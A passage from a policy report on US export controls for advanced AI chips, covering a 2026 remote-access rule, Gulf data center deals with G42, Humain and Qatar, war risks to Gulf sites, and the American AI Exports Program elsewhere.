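Parts of this criticism are overstated. The article describes "near-unfettered" access and says that state-backed Emirati companies like G42 can buy millions of chips, but the list includes only two Emirati companies, and BIS expressly excludes other state-owned corporations. The article doesn't mention the list or the 2027 expiry date. Its point about remote access was sound when the article appeared in July, but a rule BIS issued four months later addresses much of it.

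### The remote access rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, which took effect on November 19 while the agency was still collecting comments. The rule requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

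The US government had been working for some time on a rule governing remote access to AI chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that the bureau did not write.

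The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would need more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations. They would make up about 0.3 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. A large campus could therefore exceed the threshold by giving Chinese customers a tiny share of its capacity.

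Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of linked ones that work as a unit. A Chinese company might be able to stay below it by renting a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training a large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it could work for running a finished one.

The rule also applies when a data center starts out with only local customers and later takes on large Chinese ones. Its owner or operator needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

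The rule separately requires a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The UAE is not on that list, so the rule does not restore the general license requirement that stopped applying to G42 in July.

But the limit on Chinese customers almost certainly applies to G42. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centers "wherever located" and puts the limit in part 744 of the export regulations, which deals with dangerous uses and users. Under the July rule, being on the approved list does not override part 744. G42 would therefore need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, just as a data center in France or Japan would.

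This restores the most important protection that lapsed in July and improves on it by being a published rule that applies to everyone. The old limits applied only to particular licenses, whose terms were not public. The US government also threatens to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or to lower their status under export rules, which would put the UAE's place in group A:5 at risk.

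The new rule does little about the other risks. It gives American inspectors no right to enter G42's buildings, sets no standard for physical security and does not limit the size of a site. It relies on data center operators to investigate their own customers and those customers' indirect owners. That may be difficult when a Chinese company uses several layers of intermediaries, and G42 would lose business if it investigated them too thoroughly.

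The rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had required a license for the weights of certain advanced models that their developers keep private. Removing this requirement changed little in practice. But if OpenAI places its best models in Abu Dhabi, the Bureau will not have this control, and the models' security will depend largely on OpenAI, its partners and G42.

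### Whether chips still come in exchange for safeguards

Security conditions still apply to chips exported to Saudi Arabia. Humain needs a license for its chips, and its November 2025 approval came with the same kind of security and reporting requirements as G42's. Saudi Arabia would like the same treatment as the UAE, but until it gets that, BIS can set new terms for each purchase. BIS can do the same for Emirati companies that are not on the approved list.

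The UAE now gets chips for G42 mainly in return for its military support, its investments and a promise to make G42 American. The strongest remaining safeguard, the limit on Chinese customers, applies to data centers worldwide, so it is not part of any bargain with the UAE. Other protections come from the American companies that run most of the country's planned computing power. Their contracts and security teams may work well, but the US government does not control them the way it controlled a license.

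The April 2027 expiry date gives Washington a chance to impose more conditions. If G42 has to apply again, BIS could require inspections, customer records and a limit on the size of the company's sites before approving it. But BIS will have less bargaining power than in 2025, because G42 can import as many chips as it can buy and install in the nine months before the deadline, and those chips will stay in Abu Dhabi whatever BIS decides.

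## The conditions in the Gulf that made the model possible

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, published in May 2025, left open whether Washington could repeat the deals elsewhere. It suggested that officials might conclude no other country could match the Gulf's light regulation, its capital and energy, and its governments' focus on AI. The Gulf states also benefited from being swing states that both Washington and Beijing wanted on their side.

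This argument has four premises: sovereign wealth pays for the site, energy and land are cheap, the government can decide and build quickly, and China offers a credible alternative. The UAE and Saudi Arabia differ on most of them, and energy prices matter less than the argument implies. The deals also depended on the region being safe enough for data centers, which the war with Iran put in doubt in 2026.

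### Sovereign wealth

Both governments control funds that can pay for data centers without American loans. In 2025, Abu Dhabi's state funds held roughly $1.7 trillion, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund held a little over $900 billion. Reuters put the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the full five-gigawatt campus would cost about $150 billion, or 9 percent of Abu Dhabi's holdings.

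Saudi Arabia's plans are larger relative to its wealth. In September 2026, Al Eqtisadiah reported that Humain was going ahead with plans for more than six gigawatts. At the same price, that would cost at least $180 billion, about a fifth of the Public Investment Fund. The fund also has to pay for Neom and other large projects, and much of its wealth is in Saudi companies that it cannot easily sell. This may be why Humain is looking for outside investors, while G42 pays for Stargate UAE.

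Gulf money is more useful to some American companies than to others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft mostly build data centers from their own profits. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), OpenAI often rents computing power that other companies have paid for, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build. Of these companies, OpenAI and Oracle joined Stargate UAE.

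### Energy and land

At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Running all year at five gigawatts, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours, so the UAE would have to add a lot of generating capacity. Saudi Arabia has more room on this measure, because it produces more than twice as much electricity as the UAE and Humain's six gigawatts would take roughly an eighth of that output.

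Neither Gulf country's advantage depends much on the price of power. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the research organization GovAI, compared a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in the UAE with one in the United States. It found similar total costs and, unexpectedly, cheaper energy in the United States. GovAI calls these estimates provisional because public data are scarce.

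Even a large difference in energy prices would have little effect on a data center's economics. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that electricity costs an American AI data center less than 5 percent of its revenue, and that halving the price would raise the value of a 100-megawatt site by about 2 percent. Land accounts for about 1 percent of the capital cost. The Gulf states' real advantage is that they can provide a large site and connect it to power without years of waiting. The Abu Dhabi campus was to cover 26 square kilometers, an area that would be hard to assemble near most American cities.

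### Speed

In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. An American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that before the war a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months to start operating in the UAE, compared with 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany.

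A two-month lead over the United States is small, and the evidence for it is weak. The UAE estimate relies largely on Epoch AI's projections for one project, Stargate UAE, and GovAI has only moderate-to-low confidence in its figures for countries other than the United States. When GovAI made its comparison, nobody had built a data center of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE. Some American projects are also much faster than the average. The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 months.

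There is no estimate for Saudi Arabia because the model does not cover it. Before Trump's second term, the policy researcher Tim Fist told the AI publication Transformer that both countries had a record of building power plants quickly. Humain has not shown the same speed with data centers, and its first sites missed their planned opening in early 2026. Speed is probably the biggest difference between the two countries.

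### The Chinese alternative

China could not have supplied the chips. In May 2025, public reports put Huawei's expected output for the year at about 400,000 AI chips, according to Just Security. The UAE alone was to receive 500,000 chips a year, and Nvidia's chips were more advanced than Huawei's. Huawei's first known deployment abroad, in Malaysia, was to involve 3,000 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026.

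The Chinese alternative is more credible in other layers of the stack. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reported in 2025 that TAMM, an Emirati government services platform, ran on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government build a data platform in Riyadh. Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024.

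The UAE had gone further than Saudi Arabia in distancing its main AI company from China. But Lawfare notes that the Chinese investments G42 gave up passed to another fund under the same national security adviser. Both countries could therefore still threaten to use more Chinese clouds and models. Neither could fill a gigawatt campus without the United States, however, so Washington had more bargaining power than its officials' warnings about Huawei suggested.

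### How the cost model works

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a model to estimate the value of the same 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries. They assume that a large American cloud company pays for the site with its own cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips.

The paper first estimates how long the site takes to start operating. It measures the time from the announcement of comparable projects, or from the start of construction if they have no announcement date, to the first working phase. For the United States, it uses 20 projects from Epoch AI's database. Those with their own power supply took an average of 13 months, and those that waited for the grid took 25. The paper raises these numbers to 18 and 30, which average 24 months, because waiting times are growing and the database may overrepresent fast projects.

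The model estimates income and costs over 12 years. It assumes that each GB200 initially earns $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. Its price falls as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces it after four years. The model subtracts the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes. It then adds the business's estimated value after 12 years, which is eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation.

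Finally, the model discounts future income by about 6 percent a year after inflation, because money that arrives later is worth less. An American site comes out at roughly $10 billion. If all its income and costs shift by *d* years, its value becomes:

value after delay = value without delay ÷ 1.06^*d*

A one-year delay therefore costs about 5.7 percent, or $570 million. The full model gives $543 million. Doubling the electricity price costs less, at $441 million.

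Before the war, the model put the UAE first, 3.5 percent above the United States. The paper attributes the two countries' high rankings largely to speed, but two extra months are worth only about 1 percent. Most of the UAE's lead over the United States must come from other differences, such as taxes.

The UAE's lead also depends on the model's assumption that customers pay the same price everywhere. Raising revenue by 5 percent adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value, so a discount of roughly 2 percent for customers in the UAE would cancel the lead. GovAI's finding of similar costs is consistent with this, although GovAI did not include differences in grid connection times. Neither comparison shows a strong financial reason for an American company to choose the Gulf.

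### Strikes on Gulf data centers

Iran responded to the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026 by attacking Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, its strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again, according to Just Security.

Amazon's cloud normally protects customers by dividing each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate power and networks. Data copied to two zones can survive the loss of one. In Bahrain, the damage affected several zones and was more than these services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

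In September, Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*). Amazon gave no date for recovery.

Stargate UAE is not known to have been damaged, but Iran has threatened it. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the supposed site. According to The Straits Times, two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked.

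The UAE is considering ways to protect its later data centers, including air defenses, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground construction. Two people said the most sensitive systems, such as those for military data, might go inside mountains. Spreading the campus across the country would make it harder to destroy in one attack. But a war can still damage several sites, as Amazon's losses in Bahrain show, and distance makes it harder to connect chips for training a single large model.

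Construction of Stargate UAE's first phase has continued, and its first two buildings were complete about 19 months after the announcement. If their chips start working by March 2027, the project will match the prewar estimate of 22 months. This is weak evidence about future sites, because work on Stargate UAE was well under way when the war began and the project has the government's full attention.

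### A 100-megawatt site in a short war

A Just Security article co-written by two of the model's authors argued that even a fairly mild war would push the returns on a UAE data center below those on one in the United States. The article assumed a six-month delay, a 10 percent increase in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the capital cost each year.

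A hypothetical $4 billion site illustrates the effect. In the Carnegie model, computing equipment makes up about 70 percent of the cost, or $2.8 billion, and buildings, power and cooling make up the other $1.2 billion. The calculation below starts from the model's prewar values and ignores taxes on the extra costs.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the US site | Carnegie's approximate figure | $10,000 million |
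| Value of the UAE site before the war | 3.5% more | $10,350 million |
| Six-month delay | Half a year's discount at 6% | −$297 million |
| Higher construction costs | 10% of $1,200 million | −$120 million |
| War insurance | $20 million a year for 12 years, discounted at 6% | −$168 million |
| Value of the UAE site in a short war | | $9,765 million |

The UAE site ends up about 2.4 percent below the American one. The full model gives 1.7 percent, probably partly because it includes taxes. None of the three changes alone erases the UAE's $350 million lead. The delay combined with either of the other two does, but higher construction costs and insurance together do not. The UAE's position therefore depends heavily on keeping projects on schedule.

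The long-war scenario assumes a one-year delay, 20 percent higher construction costs and insurance at 1 percent. Under those assumptions, the model puts the UAE 7.8 percent below the United States and in sixth place. The simpler method gives a gap of 8.1 percent.

The cost of insurance is the most doubtful assumption. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If that is a yearly price, insuring the whole $4 billion site would cost $200 million a year, ten times the amount in the table. Over 12 years, this would reduce the site's value by about $1.7 billion, far more than any plausible delay would.

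A 0.5 percent premium can cover the insurer's losses only if the yearly chance of losing the whole site is below one in 200. That rate could be reasonable as an average over 12 mostly peaceful years, but it looks too low for a year in which Amazon lost the use of an entire region.

### Why companies keep building

The strongest reason to keep building in the Gulf is that American projects may slow down too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes growing local opposition to data centers, including county moratoriums and bills for statewide ones. A one-year delay would lower the value of an American site by about 5 percent, which would make a UAE site more valuable even after the costs of a short war, though not a long one. Building in both countries protects companies against delays in either.

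Some customers also need computing power inside the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. A government that wants its data on its own territory cannot use a site in Texas instead, so the relevant comparison is with other sites in the UAE.

State-owned builders can also accept lower returns than the model's hypothetical cloud company. G42 and Humain are part of their governments' plans to rely less on oil, so a data center that earns somewhat less than an American one may still be worth building. Their governments could also cover war losses themselves if private insurance is too expensive. That would transfer the risk to the state without reducing it, and American companies would still face service interruptions.

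Demand is a weaker part of the case. Just Security reported signs that the region's demand for the most advanced chips was weakening, and most new deals were about applying existing AI. Because a site's value depends so heavily on revenue, half-empty data centers could do more financial damage than a six-month delay.

### Which conditions survived the war

The war ended the assumption that large data centers in the Gulf were safe. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters the war was an "economic earthquake" for states that had long presented themselves as safe havens. The danger matters most for the original plan to put five gigawatts on one campus near an air base. The UAE can build smaller, better protected sites, but they will probably cost more.

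The war reduced the advantage in speed but did not remove it. Emirati officials can still approve a project and direct the utilities to supply it, but attacks have disrupted ports, and skilled workers may be harder to attract. Around 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites. The UAE could therefore lose a larger share of its AI workforce than Saudi Arabia if foreigners leave, although Saudi Arabia was already building more slowly.

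The Gulf still has land and energy, and China is still short of chips to export. The war gave the UAE new bargaining power, since Washington cited the UAE's military support when it eased the chip rules in July.

The Gulf states also still have their sovereign wealth, but they do not have to invest it at home. MGX recently increased its commitment to a data center near Paris with the French developer Mistral. If the war makes Gulf sites less attractive, these states can keep investing in AI while other countries provide the land and power.

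## Whether the model works in other countries

The Gulf model can work only in countries that can supply what the UAE and Saudi Arabia supplied, mainly money and sites with electricity. The US government also deserves credit only for deals that would not have happened without its support. South Korea, for example, can pay for data centers but hardly needs Washington's help to buy American technology. Côte d'Ivoire does need that help, but a large site is beyond its budget.

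The clearest repeat of the model so far is in Qatar, another rich Gulf monarchy. Outside the Gulf, American companies sell a lot of AI technology, but mostly through ordinary commercial deals.

Additionality is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same deal both with and without support. The evidence is indirect and includes whether the seller already had customers in the country and whether officials removed a specific obstacle.

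Washington's approval was decisive in the Gulf only because American rules blocked the chip sales without it. Most countries do not need that approval. South Korea, India, France and Côte d'Ivoire are all outside the country groups for which BIS requires a license for advanced AI chips. Washington therefore cannot offer them export approval in exchange for investments or security measures. It can offer only loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

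### The case for a repeatable framework

In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a Middle East Institute memo, Soliman (2026) argues that the November 2025 licenses for G42 and Humain matter more for the procedure they established than for their size. Soliman counts 35,000 chips, far fewer than the roughly 500,000 needed to fill a gigawatt of data center capacity. But the approvals created a legal route for much larger exports, and Soliman calls the result a "plug-and-play" framework for the other Gulf monarchies, East Africa and South Asia.

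The argument rests on the idea that leadership in AI depends on total computing power. If so, the United States gains by building data centers in friendly countries as well as at home. Soliman also thinks clear rules would lead emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese.

Soliman wanted the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements, so that companies and governments would know what to build. Soliman also wanted it to set a timeline for deliveries, because a chip loses much of its value once a newer generation appears.

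It is not entirely clear what form the model would take in an East African country. The country could copy the Gulf deals and host its own large data center, which would require a great deal of capital. Or it could rent computing power from American clouds in Abu Dhabi, which would require no new chip agreement. Renting is much easier to repeat elsewhere, but it leaves the customer without infrastructure of its own.

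### Qatar

Soliman's prediction came true for one Gulf monarchy, Qatar, ten months later. On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar.

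Qatar's deal closely follows the UAE agreement, reserving most of the chips for American operators and giving a smaller share to a national company. The announcement also ties it to an economic partnership from May 2025 worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in the United States. That is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output, so, like the UAE's pledge, it probably includes a lot of business that would have happened anyway.

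| | UAE plan, 2025 | Qatar deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 a year | Up to 300,000 in about two years |
| Share for the national company | One-fifth | One-third |
| Share for American operators | Four-fifths | Two-thirds |
| Investment pledge | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Part of a partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion |
| Security conditions | On G42's licenses until July 2026 | Rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks |

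Qatar's chip allowance would use about 600 megawatts, at 500,000 chips per gigawatt. QAI could receive almost three times as many chips as G42's November 2025 license allowed.

Qatar's deal has security conditions, which G42 no longer faces, and BIS will monitor whether the buyers comply. So Washington was still trading chips for safeguards in the Gulf after it exempted approved Emirati companies in July. But the announcement lists only the topics the requirements cover, without the detail Soliman had asked for.

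The agreement came 18 months after Trump's visit to the region, which is slow for a plug-and-play framework. Both governments evidently still think data centers in Qatar are worth building, even though the war with Iran had begun nine months before the agreement and Qatar hosts a large American air base.

Qatar is a weak test of whether the model can work elsewhere, because it has the same advantages as its neighbors. Its sovereign wealth fund holds more than half a trillion dollars, and the country is one of the world's largest exporters of natural gas. The deal shows that Washington is willing to repeat the arrangement, but not that a country without such wealth could take part.

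### South Korea and India

The first project that people outside the government linked to the export program is in South Korea, a very different kind of country from the Gulf states. Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, and the Korean retail group Shinsegae plan to build a 250-megawatt data center there. It could hold about 125,000 chips, compared with the 70,000 that Commerce most likely licensed for G42 and Humain together in November 2025.

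A site that size would cost about $7.5 billion at the price Reuters gave for Stargate UAE. Chavez does not say in Consensus Drift how the partners will divide the cost or who will run the site. A retail group and a young AI company would probably need outside investors, but South Korea has large banks and industrial companies that could provide the money.

The case for government support is weak in South Korea, a treaty ally. Its technology cooperation with the United States was already producing deals before the export program existed, and Amazon also builds there. Exporters normally need no license to send AI chips to South Korea, so the program's priority license review would add nothing.

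Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, by Winter-Levy and Tawil, treats the Reflection AI project as an early sign that Washington will subsidize deals that would have closed anyway. The concern is reasonable, but one project is weak evidence for it. The Korean press called the project part of the program, but the US government did not explicitly do so. Reflection AI is also much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, so it may have benefited more from an introduction by American officials than they would have.

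India is a clearer example of a country where companies invest without the program. In October 2025, Google announced that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. Google is providing much of the money and will run its own cloud there, whereas a company from the host country pays for Stargate UAE.

Washington's main contribution in India was to stop restricting sales. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power American cloud companies could place in India, but Commerce abandoned it in May 2025, before the export program existed. According to Chavez, commercial interest was enough to produce several deals, including Google's in India and Germany, Microsoft's in Portugal and OpenAI's in Norway.

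India and South Korea show that American AI exports do not depend on the Gulf model, because a large market can attract the investment without a sovereign wealth fund.

### France and the demand for sovereign AI

Some countries can afford American technology but do not want to depend on it. Sovereign AI means AI infrastructure or models that a state owns or controls to a degree it considers sufficient, and that degree varies by layer of the technology stack. A government may accept American chips but refuse an American cloud, because a cloud provider holds its data and can close its account.

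France, for example, chose to host its Health Data Hub, a government platform for health research, on Microsoft Azure, which caused a political controversy that lasted for years. Critics worried that the US government could get access to French health data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, strengthens that worry because it lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. France eventually switched to a domestic provider.

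A data center on French soil would not have solved this problem, because the objection was to the company's nationality. The Gulf model has American companies run the cloud so that Washington can be confident about who uses the chips, but in France, having an American company run the cloud was the reason to leave.

Winter-Levy and Tawil argue in Just Security that federal branding would make an export package an easy target for supporters of sovereign AI, since even projects without that branding have met serious opposition. In countries with such opposition, federal promotion could reduce American exports, because a company might lose a contract it would otherwise have won.

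France still uses some American technology. The Abu Dhabi investor MGX and the French model developer Mistral are building a data center campus near Paris with Nvidia as a partner and American chips. The project is a good export deal for Nvidia but a partial failure for the policy of exporting the whole stack, because American companies supply neither the main models nor most of the money.

The program's rules leave room for such arrangements. As a National Champion Enterprise, Mistral could supply the models in an American package for France. But Chavez points out that the April 2026 call for proposals never mentions sovereign AI, although White House officials had promoted the idea at an AI summit in New Delhi a few weeks earlier. A foreign government reading the call would not learn that the National Champion provision is meant to address its concerns.

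### Côte d'Ivoire and the price of finance

In poorer countries, the main obstacle is money. In 2025, the Export-Import Bank approved a $66.1 million guarantee for a national data center in Côte d'Ivoire, under which the US government covers the lender's loss if the borrower fails to repay.

A loan guarantee can make a deal possible by lowering the owner's interest rate. Suppose a data center would earn 9 percent a year on its cost, but a bank would charge the owner 11 percent interest because it considers the country risky. The owner would not build at a loss. If a guarantee lowered the rate to 7 percent, the project would become profitable. A Korean company that could already borrow at 5 percent would not need the guarantee, which would mainly raise its profit.

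The amounts are small by AI standards. At Stargate UAE's price of about $30 million per megawatt, the guarantee's $66.1 million would pay for 2.2 megawatts, or roughly 1,100 chips. A national data center also needs ordinary servers and storage, so the number of AI chips would be lower. A 100-megawatt AI site would cost about $3 billion at the same price, about 45 times the guarantee.

Other American support for digital infrastructure has been on a similar scale. Chavez gives these examples from before the export program began its work:

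| Year | American agency | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | International Development Finance Corporation | Convergence Partners' digital infrastructure fund | Up to $25 million |
| 2023 | International Development Finance Corporation | African Infrastructure Investment Fund 4, which also invests outside the digital sector | $50 million |
| 2024 | International Development Finance Corporation | Cassava Technologies, a pan-African network and data center company | $50 million |
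| 2025 | Export-Import Bank | National data center in Côte d'Ivoire | $66.1 million guarantee |

Together they come to about $191 million, less than a third of the $667 million that Humain can borrow from a Saudi state fund under two loans. The list is not complete, and the agencies could lend much more. But they would have to provide many times as much support to finance even one site on the Gulf scale.

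American companies also face stronger Chinese competition for smaller projects. China could not have supplied 500,000 advanced chips a year to the UAE, but Huawei's planned deployment in Malaysia was to use 3,000 chips, more than a data center like Côte d'Ivoire's is likely to need. The shortage of Chinese chips therefore gives American companies the least protection in these smaller markets, where their government's help would matter most.

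Huawei has other advantages in Africa. It built about 70 percent of the continent's 4G networks and is leading the expansion of 5G in more than 30 African markets, according to Consensus Drift. It sells chips, cloud services, models and applications together, and can rely on state-backed finance and Chinese diplomacy. Huawei is also an obvious data center partner for telecom companies that already buy their networks from it. It has good reason to compete hard for these customers, since the United States bars it and Europe increasingly restricts it.

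This makes Côte d'Ivoire a better example of additionality than South Korea. The guarantee addresses a specific obstacle in a region where a Chinese supplier is a serious alternative. Still, the project might have gone ahead without American help if the owner had found another lender.

### What the cases have in common

| Country | Who pays and who operates | What Washington adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
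| Qatar | QAI and American companies each operate part; the announcement does not give the division of costs | Permission to buy chips, with security conditions | Agreement in November 2026 |
| South Korea | Reflection AI and Shinsegae are partners | Little that the companies clearly need | Plan for 250 megawatts |
| India | Google invests and runs its own cloud | An end to the limits of the Diffusion Rule | Plan for a $15 billion hub |
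| France | The state is the customer and a French company runs the cloud | Nothing; fear of American access drove the change | Switch away from Azure |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Lenders, with an American guarantee | Cheaper or easier borrowing | Guarantee approved in 2025 |

Only Qatar combines the three parts of the Gulf model: a wealthy host, American operators and a chip license that Washington can withhold. The other four lack at least the license. Most of these results are promises or approvals, so they are better evidence of who wants a deal than of whether it will succeed.

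### The license as a bargaining tool outside the Gulf

Washington can add the missing part of the model, the chip license requirement, by changing its own rules. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

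The rule exempts American companies if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so Microsoft can bring chips into its own data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian cloud company has to apply for one. The exemption favors American operators, much as the UAE and Qatar agreements do, but it requires no negotiation with the host government.

If a Malaysian or Brazilian company wants a large number of chips, its government now has a reason to seek a deal with Washington by offering investment or security measures. Before the rule, it had nothing to gain from such an offer. The change could produce more agreements like Qatar's.

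A rule that lets American companies import chips freely but makes local ones ask permission could also strengthen the demand for independence. IFP expects Brazil and Indonesia, among other countries, to keep their options open between Washington and Beijing, and such a rule gives both a reason to develop a relationship with Huawei. It also conflicts with earlier American support for Brazil, where the US Trade and Development Agency had helped fund planning for data centers and cloud systems.

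The license requirement is too new to show which effect is stronger.

### Pax Silica

The State Department has tried a broader approach than negotiating with one country at a time. In December 2025, it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that agree to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were early members. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India in February.

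Pax Silica brings together countries with different strengths. Australia has minerals, Japan makes equipment and materials for chip factories, South Korea makes memory chips, and the Gulf states have capital and energy. A country that cannot afford a gigawatt campus can still take part if it supplies something the others need. The Gulf model, by contrast, requires a partner that can host and usually finance large data centers.

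The group has moved beyond its founding declaration. Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, reported on new initiatives that American officials announced in June. In August, the State Department started a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Unlike a chip deal with Qatar, which does nothing for Japan, faster trade could help every member at once.

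But Pax Silica does not replace bilateral deals for advanced chips, and membership evidently does not determine how Commerce treats a country's chip purchases. Qatar had been a member for ten months when it reached its own agreement with Commerce. Singapore was one of the first members, but BIS still placed it on the November list of countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

Pax Silica is also poorly suited to countries like Côte d'Ivoire. It can create opportunities for countries with minerals or factories, but a cooperation agreement does not pay for a data center. By July 2026, the State Department had signed more than 28 separate minerals agreements. These might bring some poorer countries into the supply chain as sellers of raw materials, but those countries would not necessarily get better access to AI in return.

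### Why companies may choose the easy markets

The American AI Exports Program is the administration's main tool for countries where chip exports do not need a license. Whether it adds much to what companies would export anyway depends on which deals it supports. Before the first application deadline, Chavez and, separately, Winter-Levy and Tawil predicted that it would support the wrong ones.

Their argument starts from the Commerce Department's decision in April 2026 to ask companies to name their own target markets and explain why exports there would serve the United States. A company that has to choose will probably pick a country where it already has customers and expects to win more, which is where it needs the least help. Few companies would begin with a country where a sale depends on months of diplomacy and a government loan.

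An agency could easily mistake the resulting sales for success. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Friendly market | Contested market |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that receive support | 10 | 10 |
| Deals that would close without it | 9 | 2 |
| Deals that close with it | 10 | 5 |
| Deals that support brings about | 1 | 3 |

The friendly market looks twice as good as the contested one if officials count signed contracts, but the contested market is three times as good if they count only the deals they brought about. Officials who want quick results and companies that want to report them both have reason to prefer counting contracts.

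Commerce could correct for this when it selects proposals, but its standard is vague. Chavez found that the International Trade Administration's call for proposals uses "national interest" in four ways without defining it. The term is the test for whether to approve a package, whether to admit a national champion and which markets are eligible, and applicants must explain how their offer meets it. These are different questions, since a Korean data center might be good for an American company and safe from diversion yet do nothing to win a market from China.

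The call lists four factors for approving a package, but Just Security notes that Commerce explains them in fewer than 70 words. Commerce also favors markets where American engagement could influence a choice between American and Chinese technology. Chavez objects that this description fits many countries and does not help rank them.

Executive Order 14320 required proposals to name target countries or regional blocs. Companies still have to name at least one, but Commerce's call for proposals makes a package eligible for any foreign market where designation would serve the national interest. Chavez sees this as a move away from geographic priorities.

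Commerce may have had good reasons for its approach. It may have wanted to collect packages first and choose priority countries later, a possibility Chavez considers. It may also have wanted to avoid offending allies with a list of priority countries after the trouble over the Diffusion Rule's tiers. Chavez thinks the comparison with the tiers is wrong, because a priority list would offer countries help instead of restricting them.

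The best defense is that companies usually know foreign customers better than officials do. Winter-Levy and Tawil partly agree, warning that government-led deals can be slow, fit the customer's needs badly and have poor commercial prospects. The projects that most need public support are also the most likely to become expensive failures. A program that backed only the projects least likely to happen without it could end up paying for data centers that nobody uses.

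They would have companies keep proposing deals but identify the obstacle that blocks each one. Commerce would then check whether its tools could remove that obstacle. A bank in Indonesia, for example, might need assurance about where its data will stay, which a loan guarantee would not provide. They would also favor large countries that might choose either American or rival technology, and uses of AI that customers would find costly to move to another supplier.

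For a few important projects, one proposal would have American officials write down what a foreign buyer needs and invite several companies to respond. The buyer would choose the winner, and the finance agencies would support whichever eligible offer it picked. For countries that worry about dependence, this would work better than a ready-made package because they would set the requirements themselves.

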